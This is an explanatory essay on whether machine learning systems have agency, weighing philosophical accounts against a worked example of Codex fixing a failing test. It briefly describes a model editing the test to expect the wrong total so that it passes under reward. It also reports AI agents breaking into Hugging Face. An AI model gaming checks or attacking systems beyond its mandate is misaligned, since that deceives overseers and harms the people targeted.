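# Do machine learning systems have agency? The case that they are blind, slow to change and without goals of their own

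## What the critics claim and how these systems work

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products today are large language models, which are neural networks that companies train on text and then use to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. The numbers that training adjusts are called the network's weights. Engineers call a model that runs in a loop with tools an AI agent. Philosophers were already using "agent" to mean someone who acts for reasons, and much of the dispute comes from the difference between the two meanings.

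Critics claim that machine learning systems have no agency, are blind, and change slowly. These claims come from different people, and each can mean at least two things that require different evidence.

### What each charge can mean

Thin agency is choosing actions because they serve a goal, wherever the goal came from. An employee shows thin agency when she catches an early train to get to a meeting her manager arranged. Thick agency requires goals of one's own, which one can set, weigh and refuse to give up for an assigned task. She shows thick agency when she resigns because she has come to think the job is pointless.

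Some critics deny that these systems have either thin or thick agency. Christophe Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns found in text. Others at the symposium argued against thick agency. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre granted that AI agents interact and adapt, but said that their goals are still assigned from outside. Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural beings, which have a source of purpose within them, and artefacts, which get their purpose from someone else. Xabier Barandiaran defined an agent as something that maintains itself by interacting with its surroundings, so that some outcomes matter to it. He argued that language models don't do this and proposed calling them intelligence without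 agency. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, similarly reserve full agency for self-producing systems, which at present are only organisms. They also relay the complaint that language models have no goal-directedness apart from their prompts. That complaint alone doesn't rule out thin agency, because a goal supplied by a prompt still counts as a goal.

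Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect, uses "blind" in a technical sense. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) called current systems "model-blind" because they fit patterns in data without a model of what causes those patterns. He argued that they therefore cannot predict the effects of an action that the data do not contain, such as a ban on cigarettes.

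"Blind" can also describe how a thing came to be. Natural selection has no plan. Variants arise, most of them fail, and the survivors multiply. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, sees simulated evolution as the leading inspiration of machine learning researchers and thinks it is a bad strategy. But a criticism of the process does not automatically apply to what it produces. Natural selection also produced human beings, and Pearl credits them with what he finds missing in machines, a mental blueprint of their environment that they can alter at will to imagine what would happen if things were different.

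Pearl's objection to evolution is partly about speed. An epidemic gives sparse and unreliable data and calls for quick action, which leaves no time to filter random mutations. Jacob Buckman makes a related point about adding skills to a network in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Here "slow to change" means that a trained system stays more or less as it is. A network needs a large dataset and a lot of computation to learn a new skill, while a person can learn from an explanation or a few examples. The new skill also often ruins an old one, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

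The charge of slowness can also be made against the whole field. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School carries in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch wrote that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has made no progress whatever" in six decades. Today's language models came later, but they do not refute the essay on his terms, because he holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to the summary of a talk by him, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", which he distinguishes from turning prompts into output. His charge of slowness therefore rests on thick agency, and better test scores would not answer it. He would be convinced,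 however, if a future model solved quantum gravity and explained why it had picked that problem and how it reached the solution.

### How a model is made

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. From a sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pre-training, the developer runs it over text from across the internet and compares those probabilities with the token that really followed. The measure of error, the loss, is

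L(w) = −log p_w(next token | tokens so far),

where w stands for the weights. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.25 it is 1.39, and at certainty it is zero.

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights:

w_new = w − η∇L(w).

The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and η is a small step size. The training software moves every weight slightly against the slope, then repeats the process with more text. Programmers don't write into the model that Paris is in France or that an open bracket must be closed. If the model has learned these things, it is because learning them lowered the loss.

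Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, argue that training is an evolutionary process and describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop measures the loss, calculates its slope, uses the slope to try a better set of weights, and repeats until improvement stops. The outer loop tries different settings for the inner one. Both loops generate candidates and keep the better ones. Donald Campbell, whose theory Nielson and Elton build on, found this pattern in all growth of knowledge. Campbell's term "blind variation" included systematic sweeps through every option as well as random variation. Nielson and Elton drop the word "blind" because it has misled people.

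Their definition is wide enough to include route-finding algorithms, Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation, and chess programs that search through future moves. Such chess programs plainly have foresight of a sort, so fitting the definition does not show that a system lacks foresight.

A gradient also differs from a mutation in that a mutation arises whether or not it is useful, while the training software computes the gradient from the error itself, so each step is already in a direction that reduces the error. A contributor to the forum discussion *Optimisation selective versus predictive* describes both training and natural selection as working locally, with little or no foresight. The slope at the current weights gives no information about whether the error falls again beyond the next rise. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the variation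 in the random numbers with which a network starts, rather than in the gradient. Training selects among them only once and has no built-in way to add new variation to what already exists.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to trial and selection. The model produces attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the training software makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the simplest version,

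w_new = w + ηR∇log p_w(attempt),

where R is the reward. An attempt with R = 0 leaves the weights alone; one with R = 1 becomes more probable next time. The model need never see a correct answer, only a score for its own. Buckman stresses how much computation and trial-and-error this takes. Developers do it in post-training, the stage after pre-training, and according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training.

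Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what a writer put next, while reinforcement learning rewards it for achieving a result. This makes a model trained with reinforcement learning harder to describe as merely completing text. It is an empirical question whether selecting for results produces thin agency or only behaviour that looks like it.

### A failing test, step by step

A trained model only turns tokens into more tokens. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes the harness OpenAI built for Codex, its software-writing agent.

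Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for delivery on orders below 50 euros and nothing on orders of 50 euros or more. A test, a small program that checks another program, enters an order of exactly 50 euros. The total should be 50, but the shop's program returns 55. A programmer asks Codex to fix the fault.

The harness first assembles a prompt from items with different roles. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own messages). The prompt lists the available tools, including one that runs commands on the computer and one that updates a plan. A developer message contains the rules on which folders the agent may write in and when it must ask permission. A description of the working folder follows, then the programmer's request.

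From this prompt, the model generates either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it should request to run the test. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the test, appends the result (expected 50, got 55) to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model might then request to open the file that calculates delivery. The harness appends the file's contents, which show that the code waives the fee only when an order is *greater than* 50. The model generates an edit to "greater than or equal to", then a request to run the test again. When the test passes, the model generates a final message saying so, and control returns to the programmer.

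A single turn can include hundreds of such calls. Codex sends the entire history with every request because it does not rely on the server to store earlier ones, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the history grows too long for the model's context window (the most tokens it can handle in one call), the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

The model's weights do not change during the repair. The prompt changes, and the model adjusts to the error message through in-context learning, which is adaptation to material in the current input. Only the corrected file and any notes that someone had saved for the harness to load would carry over to a new conversation the next day.

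The example also shows why people disagree about whether the same product is an agent. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, requires at minimum that a system have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep some representation of the state of things from one interaction to the next. The goals may come from outside the system. A bare model that processes each input separately fails the memory requirement, but the model and its harness together plausibly meet all three. As Bent notes, the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, also requires an agent to learn from its own experience. Because its weights are fixed, Codex does this only while the experience stays in the prompt.

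### Where the goal comes in

Goals enter this small job at four points, the earliest of which is the training reward. If the developer rewarded attempts that made tests pass, the weights now favour whatever made tests pass, even though this preference appears nowhere in the prompt. That is not quite the same as favouring correct programs, because changing the test so that it expects 55 would also make it pass, and would have earned the same reward in training unless the grader guarded against it.

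The developer's instructions come next and mostly set limits. The user's request then sets the specific goal. Finally, the model writes its own subgoals, perhaps with the planning tool: reproduce the failure, find the delivery rule, correct it, and check that the other tests still pass. Nobody dictated those steps, but they all serve the request and would have no purpose without it.

Cossette-Lefebvre could accept this description and still object, since other people supply the reward, the instructions and the request, and the subgoals derive from these. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, told the same symposium that designers fix the goals of such systems, the boundary between system and environment, and the limits of what the system can do. She still saw rudimentary forms of agency in these systems and preferred to speak of degrees.

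Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, distinguished minimal agency (goal-directed behaviour with some adaptive autonomy), intentional agency (which adds beliefs, desires and intentions) and rational agency (which adds the ability to revise these in response to reasons). He warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, whose own aims owe much to biology and upbringing. If he is right, the fact that a goal came from outside a system is not enough to disqualify it, and the dispute over thick agency becomes one about what a system can do with its goals, including whether it can refuse one.

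Each claim answers to different evidence:

| Claim | Who presses it | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thin agency | Hattiangadi | Behaviour tracks the wording of prompts and falls apart when the same goal needs unfamiliar steps | Models hold to a goal through new wording and obstacles, and internal states that encode the goal steer their choices |
| No thick agency | Cossette-Lefebvre, Korosec-Serfaty, Barandiaran, Deutsch | Every goal traces back to a reward, an instruction or a request | A system sets a goal nobody gave it and keeps to it against an assigned task |
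| Blind: no causal model | Pearl | Failure on interventions absent from the data | Correct answers about new interventions, drawn from an internal model that researchers can locate and alter |
| Blind: made by selection without foresight | Pearl, Buckman | Success only where training rewarded the same moves | Planning ahead in situations that training never covered |
| Slow: a trained system stays fixed | Buckman | New skills need retraining and damage old ones | Lasting skills gained in use, with the old ones intact |
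| Slow: the field has barely moved | Deutsch, about general intelligence | Flat results on tasks new to the systems | Large, sustained gains on such tasks; for Deutsch, only a system that chooses its own problems |

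## Philosophical arguments about what agency requires

Did Codex act when it repaired the shop's delivery rule, or did a long computation merely end in a corrected file? Writers on artificial systems often assume that such systems can act and do not ask how, which Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, calls a "nonchalance toward agency". Among philosophers who do ask, some examine what happens inside a system when it does something, and others examine where its goals come from or what it stands to lose.

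### Beliefs, desires and the intentional stance

A man may knock over a glass to get a waiter's attention, or because he sneezes. Since Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s, philosophers of action have usually explained the difference by what causes the movement. In the first case, the man wants the waiter's attention and believes the noise will get it, and this desire and belief together cause his arm to move. When he sneezes, no such desire or belief causes the movement, so knocking over the glass merely happens to him.

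Applying this to a machine requires definitions of belief and desire. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) follows a long tradition in philosophy and computer science by defining beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. Neither definition mentions consciousness or a body. In the repair, the belief would be an internal state of the model that represents the fact that the code charges for delivery at exactly 50 euros. The desire would be a state that represents the passing test. Together they would have to produce the edit. The edit alone cannot show that they did, because a model that had merely learned from thousands of similar corrections could produce the same edit.

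Hattiangadi denies that language models have any such states. A common argument for her position is that a model may change its answer when the user or the wording changes, while someone with a real belief would not be so easily moved. The model's outputs may only fit its inputs statistically. In reply, List cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict tokens might still come to have beliefs, because beliefs help with prediction. For example, someone predicting the last line of a test report does better by keeping track of what the program does than by remembering how test reports usually end. Levinstein and Herrmann write that whether a given model has arrived at that solution is "largely an empirical matter".

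Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the problem into questions about internal representations and questions about dispositions to act. They consider several theories of what makes a state inside the model stand for something, such as "this order is exactly at the threshold". On an informational theory, this depends on whether the state carries information about such orders, and on a causal theory, it depends on whether such orders cause the state. On a structural theory, it depends on whether relations among the model's states mirror relations among the things they stand for, so that the states for 49, 50 and 51 lie in order. On a teleosemantic theory, it depends on the state's function. Some of a frog's visual cells have the function of tracking flies because natural selection kept them for it, and training might give a model's states functions in a similar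 way. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions from these theories.

A map also represents things, but it has no desires. To have desires and intentions, a model would need steady dispositions to act, which representations do not guarantee. *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025), an article on Goldstein's research in his university's magazine, HKU Bulletin, gives the overall answer "No, not yet" but does not rule out minds in later systems.

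Daniel Dennett proposed a way to identify agents without searching for inner states. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from how its designer meant it to work, or by treating it as an agent that will do whatever serves its goals, given what it believes. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance, and he held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" by it is, by definition, an intentional system. Codex fits this definition well. If one assumes that it wants the test to pass and has just received the result "expected 50, got 55", one can predict, without knowing any of its weights, that it will look for the file with the delivery rule, change the comparison and run the test again. A thermostat barely qualifies, because treating it as wanting the room at 20 degrees yields very few predictions, and the wiring diagram yields them just as easily.

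The difficulty with Dennett's view is that it seems to make agency depend on who is watching. An observer with enough computing power could predict every token from the weights and would not need to mention goals. It would be odd if Codex were an agent for the programmer but not for this observer. Dennett replied that the observer would be missing a real pattern. But if the pattern is real, we should be able to say what makes it real without mentioning anyone's predictions.

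### List's three conditions

List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, keeps Dennett's method but treats the need to explain a system as an agent only as evidence that it is one. In the same way, a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but isn't what makes them able to. Physicists reason similarly when they infer that gravity exists from how well it explains what they observe. The change matters for AI because evidence can mislead. One might predict a system well from the intentional stance for a while, then look inside it and find nothing that works as a goal.

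His subject is free will, which he takes to consist of intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Anything with all three has free will in the sense that matters to a judge, who must distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker.

*Intentional agency* is acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A familiar objection to attributing it to a language model is that the model is only arithmetic. List answers that one system can have several correct descriptions. A computer running a spreadsheet is also a set of microchips with electricity flowing through them, but no software engineer could work from the description of the chips alone. Likewise, a woman may have gone to work because she had promised to, even if neuroscience can also describe what happened in her brain. The arithmetic is therefore not an objection by itself,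 but it would become one if describing the model in terms of goals explained nothing that the arithmetic left obscure.

*Alternative possibilities* are courses of action that the agent could take. List disagrees with Dennett, who in some of his writings held that free will does not require them. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who allegedly said that he could do no other and yet seems to have acted freely. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. In any case, anyone who explains an action has to assume that the agent had options. For example, explaining why Codex corrected the code rather than the test means assuming that it could have done either.

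Yet if someone fixes the random numbers the software uses, the same prompt should always lead to the same output, which seems to leave Codex no options. On List's view, whether an agent has options depends on the level at which it is described. A description of the request, the files and the tools leaves both edits possible, even if a complete description of the hardware would leave only one. The same is true of people if their brains are deterministic.

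*Causal control* means that the agent's mental states make the difference to what it does. For a mental state M and an action A, two things must hold:

- without M, the agent would not have done A;
- with M, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also do A.

Suppose the programmer had added that free delivery starts above 50 euros and that the test is wrong. If the goal of making the program follow the shop's rule controls the edits, Codex should leave the code alone and correct the test. Or suppose the shop keeps the threshold in a database. Codex should still find it, although the edit will look quite different. Success in both cases would be good evidence that the goal controls the edits, but not decisive evidence, because changing the wording alters the whole computation, and a shallow association between certain words and certain edits might produce the same results. To rule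 that out, researchers have to alter the internal state while keeping the prompt the same.

List thinks that "more and more such systems seem to warrant an agential description", and he allows for degrees, but he does not claim to settle whether any current system has free will. In his view, the agent would be the whole system, which for Codex means the model and harness working together. A phone does not acquire free will when its owner installs an app, just as a brain does not have free will apart from the person.

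In an October 2026 interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, List gave a shorter set of requirements for agency alone: an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with the environment in pursuit of them. A suitably organised group can meet these requirements, though a crowd moving through a square does not. List counts corporations and the Roman Catholic Church as artificial agents that existed long before computers. These examples are hard to reconcile with the view that agency needs a living body, or that an agent cannot get its purposes from its founders.

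*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, treats agency as a matter of degree. It describes an agent by how far it has each of seven capacities, which are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning from feedback, and autonomy. A sponge larva has only modest agency. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room is also a modest agent, but a grain of sand in a current is not an agent, even if it follows the same path as the larva. Codex plans far better than a larva, but it falls short of a person because people form and modify their own end goals, while humans mostly set the end goals of present AI systems. Chai and Railton treat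 this as a fact about current products and add that the general idea of agency doesn't require it.

A high score on every capacity might still miss part of what makes a system an agent. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour unified in purpose, and that existing accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. If Codex repairs the delivery rule in one run and rewrites the test in the next, each run may look purposeful, but it is hard to name a single purpose behind both.

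### What a living thing has at stake

Enactive philosophers explain minds through the activity of living bodies, and their model of agency is an organism keeping itself alive. A bacterium, for example, swims towards sugar and uses it to rebuild the membrane that holds it together. It would fall apart if it stopped doing this, so sugar is good for it regardless of what anyone else thinks. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) draws three conditions for agency from embodied theories of this kind and applies them to language models.

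The individuality condition requires that an agent be a product of its own activity. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model is not, and that its activity does not even directly affect it. The normativity condition requires that an agent generate its own norms or goals, which they say a language model does not do. The last condition, interactional asymmetry, requires that an agent be the origin and sustained source of its interactions with the environment. They find that a language model fails this condition only in part.

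Each verdict fits the repair fairly well. The model's weights did not change during the repair, and they would not have changed if every edit had failed. The programmer, not the model, cared whether an order of 50 euros carried a delivery charge. The programmer also began the exchange, but the model may initiate hundreds of tool calls within a single turn, so it does more than respond once to an outside prompt. The claim about individuality is less secure for a model in training, because in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts lead to changes in its weights, even if a grader and the training software determine those changes.

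Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models have "autonomous" agency, the kind that belongs to a self-sustaining individual. But they warn that people who dismiss these models as mere parrots overlook what the models can accomplish and how far they can change human action. They call such a system an "interlocutor automaton" or a "library-that-talks". It has no purposes of its own, but it performs tasks that human purposes structure and limit. The philosopher Luciano Floridi also regards AI as very unlike a person, but he describes it as agency without human-like intelligence. The two descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because Floridi's agency does not require a self-maintaining body.

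Barandiaran and Almendros give two arguments for why self-maintenance matters. They note that in nature mindful capacities arose through the evolution of agency, not through chess playing, and infer that calling language models agents places them on the path towards such capacities. This is plausible as history, but it doesn't show that the path is the only one. Their better argument is that a success or failure has to be a success or failure for someone. If nothing can go well or badly for a system, its goals seem to belong to whoever is using it.

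### Borrowed meaning

The words in a book are about things, but only because people write and read them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something rather than intending to act. A thought about Paris seems to be about Paris without needing a reader, which would make its intentionality intrinsic. If everything in a language model has only derived intentionality, the model has no beliefs, however useful its outputs are.

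A philosopher makes a version of this argument in *Do AI agents have minds?*, which the Australian Computer Society (ACS) republished from The Conversation. The article starts from Franz Brentano's view that every mental state is about something. It argues that perceiving or thinking about a thing means trying to pick it out, which is a task performed for a goal, so only something with goals of its own can have mental states. AI agents can develop complex and unexpected subgoals, but humans set the goals that drive them, and the article calls the subgoals "literally meaningless" apart from those human aims. It compares them to running past a defender in football, which makes sense only as a way of scoring, just as getting a ball across a line makes sense only within the game.

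In the repair, the subgoal "find the delivery rule" would indeed be pointless if nobody had asked for the fault to go away. But the football player didn't invent football either, and her coach may have told her which defender to run past. She is still acting, even if her subgoal depends on a larger goal that came from someone else. The argument also has to show that she cares about the game in a way that Codex does not care about the shop. The paper later makes this claim, and grounds caring in the processes by which living bodies keep themselves alive. The football example therefore adds little to the enactive account.

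The inference that thinking involves undertaking tasks is also open to doubt. An embarrassing memory can come back to someone who is trying not to have it. The memory is about something, but the person did not undertake the task of having it. If some mental states simply occur, a lack of goals would not rule out every kind of mental state.

Derived intentionality fits the model's outputs better than its internal states. The number 50 in the shop's program stands for euros because the shop's staff use it that way. Nobody agreed on a meaning for whatever pattern in the model tracks the threshold, and possibly nobody knows it exists. Training produced the pattern because it lowered the loss or earned reward. Someone who accepts that natural selection can give a frog's cells the function of tracking flies needs a reason why training could not do the same for such a pattern. One possible reason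 is that engineers choose the training task, while nobody chose the frog's, but it is strange for the pattern's meaning to depend on whether someone supervised the process that produced it.

### Setting goals and refusing them

In *Can machines replace human workers?*, Fernandez Macias (2026), a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides human labour into an operational part, which consists of carrying out steps that someone can specify, and an agentic part, which takes judgement and adaptation. He argues that machines can take over only the operational part. In September 2026, he applied this thinking to AI agents in Social Europe. He defined agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and proposed testing for it by asking whether something can refuse a task because of its own values or interests.

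Codex shows no agency in the repair by this test, because it never considers whether the shop ought to charge for delivery or whether its time would be better spent on another problem. Fernandez Macias accepts that people are still agents when they carry out pointless or even harmful instructions, because they are able to refuse. He argues that a person who obeys a bad order has to overcome something, such as a value or discomfort, while an AI system has nothing to overcome because it has no ends of its own that the order could conflict with.

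When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, a minority declined to take part and called the attack unethical. Fernandez Macias discounts these refusals because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which he takes to be statistical variation rather than a principled position. Requiring consistency is reasonable, and close to what Shea means by unity of purpose, but it makes his test stricter. A single refusal is no longer enough, and the system must refuse for the same reason across runs. He also expects real agents to have broken out in order to be free. This assumes that anything with goals of its own would want freedom, but an agent might care about something else.

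Statistical variation also underlies a more general objection, that a language model samples and never chooses. Suppose that, after the failed test, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to opening the delivery file and 0.1 to opening the test. Software outside the network then draws a random number, and the model opens the test in about one run in ten. On this view, the model supplies only the probabilities, and the random draw selects the file.

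Randomness cannot be the whole problem. A developer can remove it by setting the software to take the most probable token every time, and hardly anyone would say that this setting turns a non-agent into an agent. The odds also depend on the content of the prompt. If the programmer writes that the test is wrong, the odds should shift towards the test, and List's conditions concern what produces that shift. The objection is more serious when the odds are nearly even and the stakes are high. If a model would join an attack in half its runs and refuse in the other half, neither outcome shows much about what it values. A person can waver too, but she usually remembers what she did and has to live with it. Separate runs of a model start from the same weights and need not share any memory.

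The accounts give these verdicts on the repair:

| Account | Is Codex an agent here? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Only if it has the right internal causes | States that stand for the fault and the passing test, and that together produce the edit |
| Dennett | Yes | Whether talk of goals predicts a great deal of what it does |
| List | Probably, to some degree | Whether goal states explain the edits better than the algorithm does |
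| Goldstein and Levinstein | Half of the case is in place | Steady dispositions to act, in addition to representations |
| Chai and Railton | Yes, with a limited profile | How far it has each capacity; its end goal comes from the programmer |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Not an autonomous one | Self-maintenance and norms of its own |
| ACS | No | Goals that arise from staying alive |
| Fernandez Macias | No | Whether it could refuse on the basis of its own ends |

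The accounts disagree more about the source of the goal than about what Codex does with it. Those that deny agency outright would do so even if every step of the repair happened as described.

### Human goals also come from outside

As Sebo pointed out at the symposium, human goals come in large part from biology and upbringing. If a goal with an outside source cannot be one's own, as the critics' definition implies, then no human has goals of their own. List similarly points out that courts do not ask whether the accused controlled everything that formed her character, because by that standard they could never hold anyone responsible.

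The critics therefore need to identify a difference between people and machines as they are now, whatever their history. Fernandez Macias offers one when he says that an obedient person has something to overcome. But current systems can also have conflicting goals. If a user asks for malicious software from a model trained to decline such requests, the trained tendency conflicts with the instruction, and the model declines if the training worked. Fernandez Macias could reply that humans assigned both goals, but that is another argument from history, and it would also count against the agency of a soldier whose conscience came from his mother.

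A better distinction is that people revise their goals. A woman whose parents raised her to be a lawyer may practise for ten years, decide that the work does no good, and leave it to teach. She judges one inherited value by another, and the result stays with her. Codex can change its plan during a task, and a model may change its view during a conversation, but the weights stay the same and the next conversation starts from them. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree and depends on engineering. Lasting memory, or weights that changed during use, would narrow it.

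The best reply is the enactive one, that a deer's hunger is its own because the deer will starve if it does not eat. This holds whether evolution shaped the deer or an engineer built it last week. Nothing comparable happens to a language model when a repair fails. Because the reply does not depend on where a goal came from, the comparison with evolution and upbringing does not refute it.

This reply has problems of its own, however, because many human goals have little to do with staying alive. People work for decades on theorems, and some give up their lives for a cause. According to ACS's article, such thinking builds up from simpler signals that regulate warmth and nutrition. That may well be how it developed, but the reply was supposed to work without appealing to history. A cause that someone dies for is her own goal now, even though it no longer serves her body.

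An AI system might meet this requirement if it had to earn the rent for its own servers and shut down when it could not pay. Outcomes would then affect whether it continued to exist, much as they do for a corporation facing bankruptcy. If that is enough for thick agency, engineers could remove the obstacle without making the system any more intelligent. If it is not enough, because the system must also build and repair its own physical parts, then the critics are asking for artificial life. The ACS paper accepts this and allows that a conscious machine might arise in that form. Either way, the enactive argument counts against thick agency in present language models. It gives no reason to doubt that a system without a stake in the outcome can pursue a goal that someone else gave it, which is all that thin agency requires.

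### What argument cannot settle

List could agree with Barandiaran and Almendros on every fact about Codex and still disagree with them about whether to call it an agent. Facal describes the concept of agency as plural and dependent on context, and part of the dispute is about which concept to use. A biologist and a programmer can't prove each other's definitions wrong, but they have different uses for the concept. A biologist studying how minds arose has reason to care about self-maintenance, while a programmer who has to predict what Codex will do to her files has more use for an account of goals and plans.

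Other parts of the dispute are empirical. Philosophers can say that a goal must cause behaviour and persist when a prompt is reworded, but they have to examine a particular model to find out whether it has such a goal, or whether it refuses on the same grounds each time. Mathematicians have proposed formal measures of agency, but these also have to be applied to an actual system.

The choice of definition still has practical consequences. Fernandez Macias and the ACS author both conclude that humans are responsible for whatever AI agents do, and Fernandez Macias worries that talk of machine agency would let makers and operators escape responsibility. But a company and its directors can both be liable for the same harm, so regarding an AI system as an agent need not excuse the people who built or deployed it. List told Franklin and Rachman that AI systems, like corporations, can cause harm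 that nobody can trace to a particular person's decision. The law partly fills this gap for corporations by holding the corporation itself liable.

A system without agency can still be dangerous, and the critics agree with the people they criticise about this. The ACS author expects AI agents to be able to wreak havoc when their human originators do not properly supervise or understand them. Fernandez Macias compares the danger to Nick Bostrom's imagined machine, which would have no agency under Fernandez Macias's definition but turns all the matter on Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible.

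## Mathematical results on agency and on learning from data

Dennett asked what principle could decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) consider his question from the perspective of reinforcement learning and argue that it can be answered only relative to a chosen frame of reference, just as a train passenger's speed may be 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to her seat.

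### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues start from a definition that Barandiaran and two co-authors published in 2009. By this definition, an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to pursue that goal. An observer has to make a choice before checking each condition, and these four choices make up the frame.

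The need to choose a boundary between the agent and the world is the easiest to see. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which one can count as part of the person or part of the world. With a neural network, one can count the software that generates random numbers as part of the agent or leave it out. For Codex, this choice determines whether the agent makes the random draw between opening the delivery file and opening the test, or whether the draw happens to it.

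To find the source of an action, one has to decide which causes to list. Some cases are clear, such as a bird, which is the source of its wingbeats, or a wall hit by a wrecking ball, which isn't the source of its fall. In less obvious cases, a method for finding agents in a causal diagram can give different answers depending on which variables the diagram includes. Codex has no place as a source in a diagram of the repair that contains only the programmer's request and the corrected file, but it does if the diagram also includes the hundreds of tool calls in between.

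Goals are harder still, because we can describe any system that produces outputs as having one. We could say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has a mathematical version of this problem. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers therefore need another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are worth attributing to a system.

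Adaptation raises the same difficulty. A rule that gives a fixed response to each input adapts in the sense that its response changes when the input does, but not in the sense that the rule itself changes. People who disagree about whether a model with fixed weights can adapt may only be using the word in these two different senses.

Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. A driver has good reason to measure her speed relative to the road, and a programmer who wants to know what Codex will do to her files has good reason to draw the boundary around the model and its harness rather than through the middle of the network. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness might be a way to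 choose frames. If agency does depend on a frame, then "language models have no agency" and its denial are both incomplete claims, which can become true or false once the speaker specifies the boundary, the causes, the goals and the changes that count.

### Plasticity and empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, proposes a measure that needs no goal. It defines an agent as any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment as any rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation. The definitions assume only that time passes in steps and that there are finitely many actions and observations, with at least two of each.

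Their unit is the bit. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. If Y is the result of a fair coin toss and X reveals it, that is one bit; if X is irrelevant, it is zero. Directed information adds up such terms over time:

I(O → A) = Σ I(observations before action i; action i | actions before i).

Each term measures how much the observations so far tell us about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already tell us. Abel and colleagues generalise this quantity so that the observations and actions can come from different stretches of time. They then define

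plasticity = the largest I(O → A) over a chosen set of environments,

empowerment = the largest I(A → O) over a chosen set of agents.

A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank because it can bring about more outcomes. A machine that produces the same output no matter what it observes has no plasticity.

The mirror result holds because the set-up is symmetric. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's power to influence Bob's play equals Bob's susceptibility to her influence. It also follows that in some environments every agent is powerless, because nothing it does affects the environment.

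An agent's plasticity and empowerment in a given environment, measured over the same stretches of time, cannot add up to more than a fixed number of bits, which depends on how many actions and observations are available. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room on the far left, the light switches at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse receives the most new information. In the room on the far right, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse gets no information from the light except what its own actions produced. The mouse can alternate between the rooms, but it cannot have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment at the same time.

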